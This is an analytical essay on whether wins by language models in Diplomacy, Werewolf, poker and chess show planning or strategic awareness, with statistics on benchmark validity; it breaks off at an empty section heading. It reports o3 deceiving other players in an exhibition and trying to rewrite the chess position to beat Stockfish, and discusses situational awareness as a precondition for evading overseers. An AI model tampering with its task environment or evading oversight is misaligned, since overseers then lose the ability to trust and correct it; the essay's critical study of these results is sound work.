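# What game results show about strategic awareness in general-purpose language models

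## Strategic awareness, the games, and what a result could be evidence of

Games have served as tests of artificial intelligence since the 1950s, and for most of that time the players were programs built for a single game. A general-purpose language model has learned from broad text and a wide range of tasks, with no special training for the game it is playing, yet it can play Diplomacy, Werewolf or poker against other models after reading a few pages of instructions. Its messages to the other players, and often its private notes and reasoning, are saved in a transcript. People who read these transcripts, or who look at the table of winners, are often convinced that they have seen planning, scheming or even some kind of awareness.

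Whether game results show strategic awareness in language models depends on what else could have produced the same games. In June 2025, Every, an online publisher that also sells AI software and consulting, streamed an exhibition called *AI Diplomacy*, in which language models played the seven great powers in the board game Diplomacy. Its page lists 18 models, seven to a game, including OpenAI's o3, several of Anthropic's Claude models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1. The number of games is unclear. A newsletter from Every (2025) gives "dozens", lasting up to 36 hours each, while the makers' launch post on Product Hunt's *AI Diplomacy* page gives "countless".

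In that launch post, the makers called o3 "a master manipulator" that had won by lying and backstabbing, and they reported that Claude 4 Opus refused to betray anyone, even when losing. Alex Duffy, who built the exhibition, wrote in Every that Claude often stubbornly chose peace over victory. The newsletter also describes a game in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing Germany, looked likely to win. o3 led a coalition to stop it while secretly keeping Germany from elimination, then turned and took the win itself.

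This may all be accurate as an account of events. But calling a model a manipulator also makes a claim about what produced its messages, and it encourages readers to expect the same behavior when the model manages an inbox or negotiates a salary. Duffy meant it that way, since he wanted to find out which models were trustworthy.

### How the games work

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each control one of the great powers of Europe in 1901: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 34 scoring territories, called supply centres, and the first player to own 18 wins. Each power starts with three units, except Russia, which starts with four. Each unit is an army or a fleet. A power can keep only as many units as it owns centres, so capturing centres lets it support more units, which makes further captures easier.

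Players begin a turn by exchanging messages, many of them private, and their promises are not binding. In Every's version, each model could send up to five messages per negotiation round. After negotiating, all players secretly write orders for all their units, and the orders take effect at the same time. A unit can hold its ground, move to a neighbouring province, support another unit, or, if it is a fleet, carry an army across the sea. Each unit has a strength of one, and each valid support adds one. The stronger side takes the province, and a tie leaves all the units where they were.

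The support order is central to the game. Suppose a German army in Munich moves on Burgundy, where a French army holds. The attack fails because it is one against one. If an Italian army in Marseilles supports the German move, it is two against one and the French army has to retreat. However, Germany cannot see Italy's order until it is too late to react, and Italy may have promised the same army's support to France. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) describes a zero-sum game in which players must nevertheless build coalitions. Players call the version with free negotiation "full-press" and the version without any messages "no-press".

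Werewolf is a party game in which a few players are secretly werewolves and know one another, while the others are villagers who each know only their own role. At night the werewolves choose a victim, who leaves the game. By day the survivors discuss who the werewolves might be and vote one player out. The villagers win when no werewolves remain, and the werewolves win once they are as numerous as the villagers. Most versions add special roles, such as a seer, who learns one player's identity each night and must decide how openly to use it. Players do almost nothing but talk and vote. A werewolf who tells the truth loses, so the rules all but require lying, whereas a Diplomacy player can in principle win while keeping most promises. Poker, the third game that recurs in this literature, hides cards instead of roles, and the deal adds real chance.

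A language model takes in text and puts out text, so it needs a harness, also called scaffolding, to play any of these games. The harness is the software around the model that describes the game to it, prompts it, keeps its notes and submits its moves. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) later published their harness in *Democratizing Diplomacy*. It builds on an existing game engine and turns the board into text. For each unit, it lists the nearest enemy units, the nearest supply centres still to be won, and the shortest path to each. The prompt also includes the power's goals, a private diary, the orders of earlier turns with their results, all legal moves, and a label for the relationship with each other power, on a five-step scale from enemy to ally. The model then sends its messages and writes its orders in standard notation. If an answer is late or in the wrong form, the harness prompts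 the model again. If that also fails, by default the unit holds or the power sends no message.

The harness does some of the calculations that human players do in their heads, such as counting how many moves separate an army in Venice from one in Vienna. Readers also can't tell from the board alone whether a model chose not to move or failed to produce a usable answer.

### Planning and two kinds of awareness

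The terms "planning" and "strategic awareness" are used in this debate today largely because of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith identified three properties that an AI system would need before we had reason to fear that it would seek power over people. The system would have advanced capabilities, meaning that it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It would also engage in what he calls agentic planning, and have strategic awareness.

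Carlsmith counts a system as planning if it has objectives, uses some model of the world to work out which actions lead to which outcomes, and then takes actions because it expects their outcomes to rate highly by those objectives. He does not require any particular algorithm. The system's internal process need only be close enough to this description that we can use the description to predict the system's behaviour.

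He counts AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, as a planner, along with MuZero, which learns a model of a game and uses it to look ahead. He doesn't count a thermostat. He leaves open the case of AlphaStar, which plays the computer game StarCraft. It carries out complex and flexible strategies over long stretches of play, but he does not think this settles whether it acts in light of long-term consequences. Even skilled play over a long game can therefore leave open whether a system plans. He also excludes systems that merely generate plans. A language model that continues the words "here is an excellent business plan" has produced a plan without using it to pursue anything. The same caution applies to a Diplomacy diary in which a model writes that it will lull Germany now and strike in the autumn, because the written plan doesn't establish that the model's orders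 came from it.

Carlsmith calls a planner strategically aware if it makes plans using a model of the world that is broad and accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real environment. As a test, he suggests asking what would happen if the system gained more computing power, and what would happen if it tried to keep people from switching it off. A strategically aware system could answer both questions about as well as a human can. AlphaGo is a superb planner but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the game of Go.

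Language models raise the opposite difficulty, because it is doubtful whether they use what they know about the world to make plans. Their training text is full of coups, takeovers, elections and office politics, and many of them will answer Carlsmith's test questions fluently. Carlsmith makes the point about GPT-3, the leading language model of the time. Even if such a system had a sufficiently rich picture of the world, it would have to use that picture in generating plans to count as strategically aware.

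Situational awareness is a different concept with its own literature. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) requires a model to know in technical detail how developers build, train, test and deploy models like itself, to be able to recognise which of these stages it is currently in, and to know that all this applies to itself. The paper explains the last condition with a story about the actor Brad Pitt, who wakes with total amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He now knows a fact about Brad Pitt, but he will not look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. A language model can likewise know a great deal about safety tests without connecting any of it to the conversation it is in.

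The debate about strategic awareness does not depend on whether models are conscious, though the word "awareness" may suggest that it does. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), an earlier and influential paper, explicitly treats situational awareness as a matter of degree, open to behavioural testing, and distinct from the notions of awareness in philosophy and psychology. Strategic and situational awareness are connected in the argument about risk. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's conditions and lists situational awareness among the preconditions, presumably because a system that wanted to evade its overseers would have to know that it had overseers.

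### Five claims about a model that wins

With these terms in hand, one can separate what people tend to run together when a model does well at Diplomacy.

1. The model plays competently. It submits legal orders and does better than some stated baseline, say a player that moves at random.
2. It plans within the game. What it does this turn depends on what it expects to follow several turns later.
3. It models its opponents. It forms expectations about what particular players believe and want, revises them as the game goes on, and acts on them.
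4. It understands power outside the game, which is strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense.
5. It knows its own situation: that it is a language model, that the "war" is a test or a show, and that people are watching.

Each claim asserts more than the one before it about things that a game's record does not contain, but the later claims do not depend on the earlier ones. For example, a model might know that it is a language model in an evaluation and still play Diplomacy badly.

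Describing play in the exhibition as manipulation makes the claim about opponents, because o3 would need some expectation of what Germany would believe in order to manipulate it. Duffy and colleagues make a claim about as strong in their paper. They say that the timing of betrayals and the long-term planning they observed demonstrate "strategic reasoning beyond pattern matching".

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) defines opponent modelling by behaviour alone: an agent has it, functionally, when its behaviour is consistent with holding, updating and using models of other players' minds. This definition is practical because it avoids arguments about machine cognition, but an agent can meet it without modelling anyone's mind. In one of the paper's games, each player draws a hidden number from one to six and claims a number at least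 that high, and the other player may challenge the claim. A single figure for each language model, its general tendency to bluff, predicted held-out choices at least as well as every equilibrium theory the researchers tried. A player with a fixed habit of bluffing would make much the same choices, even though bluffing well seems to require a view of the opponent. The paper does not claim that performance in such games carries over to ordinary social life.

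*Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) separates three abilities that are often hard to tell apart from a good result alone: matching how often a player makes each move, recognising which strategy that player follows, and applying the rule that links one move to the next. Only the last is close to what people mean when they say a model understands a strategy.

### Whether the score fits the name

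Psychologists have long asked whether a questionnaire named after a trait measures that trait. They call this construct validity, and researchers who study language models have recently adopted the concept. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define it as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon the benchmark targets. With 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 53.4% came with any evidence for construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

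Their review breaks a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric, and the scheme fits Diplomacy well. The metric is wins, or supply centres at the end. The task is to play one power, through a certain harness, against certain opponents. The phenomenon is harder to identify. "Diplomacy under these conditions" is safe but not very interesting. "Strategic reasoning" requires a larger inference, and "strategic awareness" a much larger one, because it also concerns a world that the board doesn't represent at all. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities, and readers of a Diplomacy league table are tempted to treat its results the same way.

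A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with those of other tests of the same thing, and discriminant validity if they agree less well with tests of something else. Duffy and colleagues report that their Diplomacy scores correlate at 0.65 with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They offer this as a sign that the benchmark ranks models sensibly, which it is. But Chatbot Arena does not test strategy, and its ratings account for about two fifths of the variation in Diplomacy scores. This may be because strategy draws on general ability, but the Diplomacy scores may also mostly reflect which models are larger and better trained, since those models do better at nearly everything. Kearns found a broader version of this problem. When researchers apply the standard statistical models of human ability to benchmark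 scores, the resulting "capabilities" are often stand-ins for the size of the language model.

### Rival explanations

Bean and colleagues advise benchmark designers to measure the target phenomenon and nothing else. In games between language models, four things besides strategic awareness are especially likely to affect the result.

One is luck, which affects results even though Diplomacy has no dice and Every says in its rules that the game involves no luck. Because orders are simultaneous, a player must often guess between two equally sensible defences. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same position can lead to different messages and orders on two runs. A power also gains a great deal when its neighbour happens to collapse early. Duffy and colleagues list the high variance of matches among the reasons Diplomacy had been so hard to study. Dozens of games also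 provide relatively few per model. If there were 36 games, an invented figure, each of the 18 models would play 14 on average, spread over seven different powers, and some model would finish first even if all were equally skilled.

A win can also reflect weak opponents. A lie that a careful player would have seen through can win a game against a careless one. Every's newsletter describes a game in which Alibaba's QwQ-32B, playing England, wrote 300-word diplomatic messages and was eliminated early. Success against such players takes less skill than success against experts. When a visitor to Product Hunt asked how the models would do against a human, the makers replied that they hoped to launch that next.

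Prompting and the rest of the harness also affect results. A model that schemes after being told to win a game famous for scheming may simply be following instructions. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, make this complaint about much of the research on whether AI systems pursue hidden goals. They compare a language model to an accomplished actor, who can play an autocrat or a gangster convincingly without revealing anything about how the actor behaves off stage. Wording alone can change a model's behavior substantially. GPT-4o-mini looked honest in the first version of Pechon-Elkins and Chun's bluffing game, with a bluff rate of 0.08, but when they framed the game differently its rate rose to about two thirds, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 0.59.

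Their paper also shows how the software itself can make a model appear to have a personality. It corrects their first release, in which a cap on answer length had caused some models to return nothing, and the program that read the answers had silently filled the gaps with fixed actions. As a result, the profile they had published for Kimi K2 was invalid, and in a word-matching game more than a third of the recorded moves were artefacts of this kind. Nobody would have noticed the errors from the scores, and finding them required going back to the raw transcripts.

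The last rival explanation is recall. People have written about Diplomacy for decades, and language models get much of their training text from the internet, which has openings, standard alliances, advice on when to betray and records of play. Researchers call it contamination when test material appears in training data. Duffy and colleagues argue that the game is too open-ended to be solved by memorisation. This is surely right for whole games, since no two run alike. But a player can get a long way with a remembered opening and rule of thumb, and Bean and colleagues warn that memory of partial answers or closely related material can also undermine a result. *GENSTRAT* (2026) responds to this problem with a program that keeps generating new two-player betting games whose rules no model can have read about.

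These rival explanations threaten different claims. Luck and weak opponents cast doubt even on the claim that a model plays competently. Recall casts doubt on the claim that it plans, but not on its competence, since a model can play well from memory. Prompting is the most serious threat to claims about a model's character, such as that it is peaceful or treacherous.

### When a result counts

A result is therefore evidence of planning only if it is more likely when the model plans than when a rival explanation is true. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters.

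Suppose an observer thinks a model's play is explained by either planning or recall, and considers the two equally likely. (Real models may well do some of each, which the example ignores.) If the model plans, it wins an ordinary game with probability 0.6. If it works from recalled strategy, it wins with probability 0.45. By Bayes' rule, a win should raise the observer's belief in planning only from 50% to 57%, which is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.45), even if the victory looked brilliant.

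Suppose the model plays on an altered map, where published advice no longer fits. A model that relies on recall would win there with a probability of only 0.2, while one that plans would still win with a probability of 0.6. A win on this map raises belief in planning to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. Losses are also informative, and more so on the altered map.

| Result (invented numbers) | Probability if the model plans | Probability if it recalls | Belief in planning afterwards |
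|---|---|---|---|
| Win, ordinary game | 0.60 | 0.45 | 57% |
| Loss, ordinary game | 0.40 | 0.55 | 42% |
| Win, altered map | 0.60 | 0.20 | 75% |
| Loss, altered map | 0.40 | 0.80 | 33% |

The planner wins equally often in both tests, so the whole difference comes from the recall column, which reports of game results usually leave blank. Playing more games doesn't fill it in. If recall would also win an ordinary game with probability 0.6, the two explanations predict the same thing, and the observer is still at 50% after a thousand wins. More games help rule out luck, but testing the other rival explanations requires a different kind of game or a different comparison.

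Striking stories are the weakest evidence by this standard. Summerfield and colleagues give an example from the attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned sign language, saw a swan and signed "water bird", and the anecdote became famous. But her trainers had no estimate of how often, among the thousands of signs she made, two would form an apt phrase by chance. The story of o3 and the coalition against Germany has the same weakness. Seven models exchanging messages for dozens of game years produce an enormous amount of text, and a reader looking for a well-timed betrayal would probably find one even if no model had planned it.

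Summerfield and colleagues also discuss a study in which language models played chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, and the researchers reported that some models hacked the game. They agree that o3 did, since it tried to rewrite the position in 74% of games. But the study also counted merely unexpected moves as hacks, on the grounds that they might be meant to confuse the engine. An unexpected move in chess is very often just a bad one. When promised support fails to arrive in Diplomacy, the reason is similarly unclear, because the player may have lied, changed its mind or got the notation wrong. In tests by Duffy and colleagues, the game engine rejected between 6 and 14% of the models' orders as invalid.

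Claude's peaceful play in the exhibition could have several explanations. Claude may have a settled aversion to betrayal, it may have learned in training to be agreeable and never grasped that the game rewards a timely break with an ally, or it may have taken its cue from a phrase in the prompt. King's College London's *Shall we play a game* provides limited further evidence. It describes simulated nuclear crises in which three leading models all built up reputations and then exploited them. Claude was "the master" at this, but only in the scenarios without a deadline. If both accounts are right, Claude's peacefulness was specific to the exhibition's game and instructions, and a change as small as a deadline may alter how it plays.

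## Reading a win rate: number of games, seats, opponents and scoring

The most modest of the five claims about a model that wins is that it plays competently, and a win rate is the natural evidence for it. But a win rate needs a basis for comparison, and an exhibition offers little. Every's 18 models shared seven seats, so the line-up had to change from game to game, and it is hard to compare a win as Turkey against one group of rivals with a win as England against another. Duffy and colleagues' benchmark removes this problem by holding nearly everything fixed. The tested model always plays France, and Devstral-Small, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), plays the other six powers. Each tested model plays 20 games, with three rounds of negotiation before each set of orders, and a game stops at the end of 1925 if nobody has won.

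This is a sensible design for comparing models, because two models that both play France against Devstral-Small can differ in their results only because they play differently or because of chance. How much chance affects the results depends on the number of games and on what the score measures.

### What the score rewards

The benchmark's results table gives an average score for each model, not a win rate. The formula for a single game is:

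Game Score = Y_alive + SC + 1_winner × (Y_max − Y_win)

Y_alive is the year in which the power was eliminated, or the final year if it survived. SC is the number of supply centres it held at that point. The last term is the number of years remaining if the model won, and zero otherwise. The published scores of between 29 and 42 make sense only if years are counted from 1900, so that 1925 counts as 25.

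A France that survives to 1925 with ten centres therefore scores 25 + 10 = 35. A France that wins in 1915 with 18 centres scores 25 + 18 + 10 = 53, if we take the formula literally and give the winner full credit for never having been eliminated. Duffy and colleagues work no example, so it is also possible that a winner's years alive stop at the victory. The bonus for speed would then cancel out, and every win with 18 centres would score 43, whether it came in 1908 or 1925. One reason to prefer the literal reading is that it gives faster wins a higher score.

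| Outcome for France (literal reading) | Years | Centres | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminated in 1912 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Survives with its three opening centres | 25 | 3 | 0 | 28 |
| Survives with ten centres | 25 | 10 | 0 | 35 |
| Survives with 17 centres | 25 | 17 | 0 | 42 |
| Wins in 1925 with 18 centres | 25 | 18 | 0 | 43 |
| Wins in 1915 with 18 centres | 25 | 18 | 10 | 53 |

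Much of any score comes from survival. A France that only kept its opening centres for 25 years would score 28, including 25 points for surviving. The lowest average in the table is 29.4, by Google's small gemma-3-12b. If that model survived all its games, survival accounts for 85% of its score. The top average is o3's 41.2, and the same 25 points make up 61% of it. The top average is 40% higher than the lowest, but without those points it is nearly four times as high, at 16.2 to 4.4.

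The average also doesn't show how often a model won. A model that played France, held 17 centres at the end of every game and never won would average 42, more than o3's 41.2. A model could also average 41.2 by winning half its games in 1915 and scoring 29.4, the same as gemma-3-12b, in the other half. To judge whether a model can win a game of Diplomacy, readers need the wins listed separately.

The models are also given a different goal from the one the score measures. The standard instructions for writing orders read "Control 18 supply centers. Nothing else will do." Suppose that in 1920 a model can either sit on eight centres until the end, for a score of 33, or gamble on an attack that brings immediate victory, for 48, or immediate elimination, for 20. A model that cares only about winning should gamble at any odds, while one that wants the best score should gamble only if the attack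 has more than a 46% chance of success. So a model that follows its instructions literally may rank below a cautious one, and the table would not show why.

### What the table can separate

Duffy and colleagues list the Diplomacy scores and Chatbot Arena ratings of 12 models. Of the models that stood out in Every's exhibition, the list includes o3 but not Claude 4 Opus or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Model | Diplomacy score | Score less 25 | Chatbot Arena rating |
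|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 | 16.2 | 1451 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 | 15.6 | 1420 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 | 14.5 | 1409 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 | 14.1 | 1396 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 | 14.0 | 1330 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 | 13.1 | 1316 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.4 ± 2.1 | 10.4 | 1397 |
| c4ai-command-a | 32.8 ± 1.3 | 7.8 | 1345 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 | 7.3 | 1319 |
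| qwen3-30b-a3b | 31.6 ± 1.3 | 6.6 | 1329 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 | 6.1 | 1349 |
| gemma-3-12b | 29.4 ± 1.0 | 4.4 | 1340 |

What the ± denotes matters a good deal, but the paper does not define it. It could be the standard deviation of single games, the standard error of the average, or half the width of a 95% confidence interval, a range constructed so as to contain the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. Duffy and colleagues also report that o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 0.65 points with a p-value of 0.79, meaning that two equally good models would show a gap at least that large 79% of the time. The p-value would be about 0.55 if the ± were standard deviations, 0.89 if they were standard errors, and 0.79 if they were 95% half-widths. The version of the paper published at the AAAI conference in 2026 also puts 95% intervals on its persuasion results, so the ± very likely denotes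 95% half-widths.

The margin on a difference between two models is the square root of the sum of their squared half-widths. For o3 and Llama-3.3-70B, which came sixth, the margin is √(3.1² + 2.5²), or 4.0 points, which is larger than the 3.1-point gap between them. The gap is also smaller than the margin for every other pair among the first six, so the benchmark cannot rank those models. It does show that any of the six plays better in this setting than any of the last five. Qwen3-235B falls between the two groups, clearly behind o3 but within the margin of Llama-3.3-70B.

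Some of the smaller gaps, such as the one between Mistral-Small and gemma-3-12b, pass the test only narrowly. I would not rely on these, because 12 models make 66 pairs, and about three of those pairs would pass by chance if all the models were equally good.

The half-widths also show how much scores vary from game to game. With 20 games, o3's ± 3.1 implies a standard deviation of about 7 points between single games. Kimi-K2's is about 8, and gemma-3-12b's is little more than 2, because a weak France rarely gets far from its starting position. If the true gap between o3 and Kimi-K2 is as small as the measured one, a test would need more than 2,000 games per model to have a good chance of detecting it. Duffy and colleagues suggest more trials, or a later final year, to sharpen the benchmark. Running o3 through its 20 games cost them $250, so 2,000 games would cost $25,000.

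### Five wins in twenty

Most reports about games between models give wins instead of scores, and wins carry less information per game. Suppose a model wins 5 games out of 20. Its win rate is 25%, well above the 14.3%, or one in seven, that each player would average if all seven were equally good and every game had a winner. The usual way to put a 95% interval around a proportion p from a small number n of games is Wilson's, with z = 1.96:

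centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.25 and n = 20, the centre is 0.290 and the half-width 0.178, so the interval runs from about 11% to 47%. The model could therefore be worse than average, or it could be good enough to win nearly half its games against six opponents. An average player would win five or more games out of 20 about 15% of the time. If 12 average players each played 20 games, the chance that at least one of them won five or more would be about 85%, and that player's result would very likely be published.

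| Result | Win rate | 95% Wilson interval | Excludes one in seven? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 wins in 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% | No |
| 5 wins in 20 | 25% | 11% to 47% | No |
| 25 wins in 100 | 25% | 18% to 34% | Yes |

It takes roughly 100 games to distinguish a true win rate of 25% from one in seven, using the usual standard that a test should give a false positive at most 5% of the time and detect a real difference 80% of the time. Comparing two models takes more games because both win rates are uncertain. If one model's true win rate is 25% and the other's is one in seven, each model needs to play about 215 games.

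### The seat and the opponents

One in seven is also often the wrong baseline. The seven powers start with unequal chances, and France's are among the better ones, but games that stop in 1925 without a winner lower every power's win rate. For a model that always plays France, the fair comparison is Devstral-Small's win rate as France against six copies of itself.

Duffy and colleagues report something close to this. Devstral-Small won 3 out of 10 games as France with the plain prompts, and 9 out of 10 after they rewrote the prompts. Ten games are too few to fix a baseline, as the interval above shows, but the first result suggests that a model that won a quarter of its games as France might be doing no better than the opponents would have done in its place.

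Those opponents are not strong. Duffy and colleagues chose Devstral-Small for testing improvements to the prompts because it got a relatively large share of its orders wrong. They also found that many smaller models ordered more than half of their units to stay put. Against such opponents, a model playing France could do well by repeatedly moving into weakly held provinces, without much foresight or any persuasion.

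Using the same model in all six opposing seats also makes the results depend on that model's weaknesses. If Devstral-Small has a blind spot, such as leaving Munich empty after a friendly message, all six opponents share it, and a player that happens to exploit it gains all over the map. Playing 20 such games only repeats the test against the same weaknesses. In one game of a different kind, Kimi-K2 played Turkey with o3 as neighbouring Russia. It handed over Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire and lost its last centre by the autumn of 1905. A single game from a different seat cannot overturn a ranking, but it suggests that Kimi-K2's second place against six copies of Devstral-Small may not hold against other opponents. Duffy and colleagues list the single seat, the 1925 cut-off and the narrow choice of opponents among their own limitations.

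### Strategy or general quality

The correlation between Diplomacy scores and the Chatbot Arena ratings in the table's last column is 0.65, and Duffy and colleagues call it clear. With only 12 models, its 95% interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.89. General quality as Chatbot Arena measures it could therefore account for anywhere from less than 2% to about 80% of the variation in Diplomacy scores.

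The correlation also depends heavily on the top four models in Diplomacy (o3, Kimi-K2, gemini-2.5-flash and o4-mini), which all have Arena ratings of 1396 or more. Among the other eight, the correlation is about −0.06. That is weak evidence either way, because the sample is small and the ratings are similar. But the overall correlation of 0.65 mostly reflects four generally strong models doing well, and it gives little reason to think that the two measures agree on the rest.

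Llama-3.3-70B came sixth in Diplomacy despite having the lowest Chatbot Arena rating of the 12 models. Mistral-Small, which has a higher rating, came second to last, 7 points behind Llama. That gap is far too large to be due to chance, so the benchmark measures something that Chatbot Arena does not. This could be strategy, but one model may instead write valid orders more reliably, or be more inclined to attack when nobody has told it to.

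*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* shows one way to separate reliability from playing strength. The paper analyses about 38,000 matches in 30 two-player text games, played by 57 models and by people. It estimates separately whether a match ends early, because a player runs out of time or keeps making invalid moves, and who wins if the match runs its course. A model can therefore do well on one measure and poorly on the other. This separation is harder with the Diplomacy harness, which replaces unusable orders with holds that can't be told apart from timid play in the score. Reporting each model's rate of invalid orders beside its score helps, and Duffy and colleagues report both, but the two figures don't show how many points were lost to bad orders.

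### Game Arena and the all-play-all design

A benchmark can have every model play every other instead of one fixed opponent. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science competitions, did this in Game Arena, which they launched with chess in August 2025. According to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the ranking is based on more than a hundred matches between each pair of models, and the harnesses and game environments are open source.

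A hundred matches per pair is a reasonable number. If one model wins 60 of 100 decisive games, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from just over 50% to 69%, barely enough to call it the better player. *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* describes a smaller Werewolf tournament run by the French start-up Foaster, in which seven models played ten matches per pair, for a total of 210 games. Ten matches give little information about any one pair, since a 7–3 result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 40% to 89%. The Decoder reported that GPT-5 came out on top "by mastering manipulation and strategic thinking". GPT-5's overall lead rests on 60 games, which is stronger evidence, but the win count doesn't show that manipulation or strategic thinking produced the lead.

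Google also held a public chess exhibition, a knockout between eight models, and left the results out of the final ranking. This was wise, because even a model that beats every rival 60% of the time has only a 0.6³, or about 22%, chance of winning all three rounds.

### Who gets the credit in Werewolf

Game Arena added Werewolf and poker in February 2026. Kaggle's *Evaluating LLMs by finding werewolves* (2026) presents Werewolf as the platform's first team game. Team games complicate ratings because models are rated individually but win or lose as a side. If a strong seer wins the game for three weak villagers, all four are credited with the win.

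Rating systems usually deal with this by adding up the skills of each team's members. TrueSkill, a system developed for online games, estimates each player's skill, with an uncertainty, and predicts the winner from the difference between the two teams' totals. If teammates change from game to game, a strong player gradually stands out because its teams keep winning whoever else is on them, but this takes many games. If six villagers contribute equally and one of them improves, the team improves by a sixth as much as it would if all six did. The number of games needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so detecting one villager's improvement takes about 36 times as many games as detecting the same improvement in all six.

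Werewolf results are also harder to interpret because the sides are unequal by design. Adding up the players' skills at TrueSkill's default values would make six villagers practically certain to beat two werewolves. That prediction is wrong because it ignores the werewolves' advantage of knowing who everyone is, so a benchmark has to account for role. *Werewolf Arena* (2024) uses eight players, two of them werewolves, a balance chosen so that a model playing against itself wins about equally often on each side. Foaster rates each role separately, which shows whether a model is good at lying, at catching liars, or at both. A combined rating can't show this, though it is the main thing to know for anyone worried about deception.

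*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) shows that Game Arena's Werewolf table ranks models by an "Equilibrium Rating". The name suggests a method from the family that began with Nash averaging, which *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) introduced. An ordinary average win rate depends on which models are playing. Suppose model A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. Each model then averages 50%. If two more copies of B join, A's average rises to 60% and C's falls to 40%, although neither model has changed.

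Nash averaging avoids this by imagining two people who each pick a model to play a match, each trying to outguess the other. In equilibrium, they pick A, B and C a third of the time each, and any copies of B share B's third. Each model's rating is its expected result against that mixture, so all three stay at 50%. This matters for ranking language models because companies often enter several closely related versions. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* develops an equilibrium rating for language models, and questions whether rising ratings on sites like Chatbot Arena reflect progress across the skills people care about. Kaggle's rating is probably of this kind. If so, it corrects for an uneven mix of opponents but not for a small number of games, and it doesn't show which villager was responsible for the team's win.

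### Luck in poker

Game Arena's poker is heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, in which two players can bet any amount they have. Kelly says that models must overcome "the luck of the deal", but this luck is easy to underestimate. Suppose the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of 10 big blinds (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), and one model is truly better by 0.1 big blinds per hand. These figures are invented but not unreasonable. The average result over n hands then has a standard deviation of 10/√n big blinds, so it takes 40,000 hands for the model's edge to be twice that. If the edge were five times as large, it would take 1,600 hands.

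Organisers can remove some of the luck by dealing the same cards twice with the players' seats swapped, so that neither side gets better cards overall. Without this, a televised final between two models is poor evidence of which one plays better.

### The rankings, and why they stop short of human level

In the rankings that Kelly published on 2 February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf, with the Werewolf table dated 22 January. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* says they lead all the rankings, but Kelly claims this only for chess and Werewolf, and says that the final poker table would follow on 4 February. Kelly is a product manager at Google DeepMind and calls the platform independent. The Gemini models' lead is not evidence of bias, but because Google runs the rankings, it is useful that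 the harnesses are open source. The rankings date from early 2026 and do not cover models released since.

Kelly also credits the Gemini models with noticing when Werewolf players' votes contradict their claims, but a rating can't confirm how a model wins.

Nor does a rating show how well the models play by human standards. The chess table uses Elo ratings, which turn the difference between two players' ratings into an expected result:

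expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 200 means 76%. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would leave all the predictions the same. If no human has played in the pool, the ratings have no connection to human ratings, even if they look like a grandmaster's, and the top-rated model could be a world-class player or just the best of a group of beginners.

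Chess has an outside reference point in specialised engines such as Stockfish, which Google said at the launch would beat every frontier model "without a doubt". Werewolf between language models has no such engine. Adding human players to the pool would provide a reference point, as researchers on purpose-built Diplomacy agents have done. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press* (2020) reports on an agent for Diplomacy without messages that played against people and ranked in the top 2% of them.

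Even then, the conclusion can depend on how scores are combined. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* re-examined programs that play Atari video games, comparing their scores with people's. Under Nash averaging, human performance tied with the best programs, which suggested that programs did not yet play Atari better than people.

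## Separating the model from its prompt and harness

All the scores so far measure a model and its harness together. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote their prompts, Devstral-Small won three times as many games playing as France, although the model had not changed. Before treating a win as evidence that a model plans, one has to find out how much of the planning the software and its developers had already done.

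### What the harness does for the player

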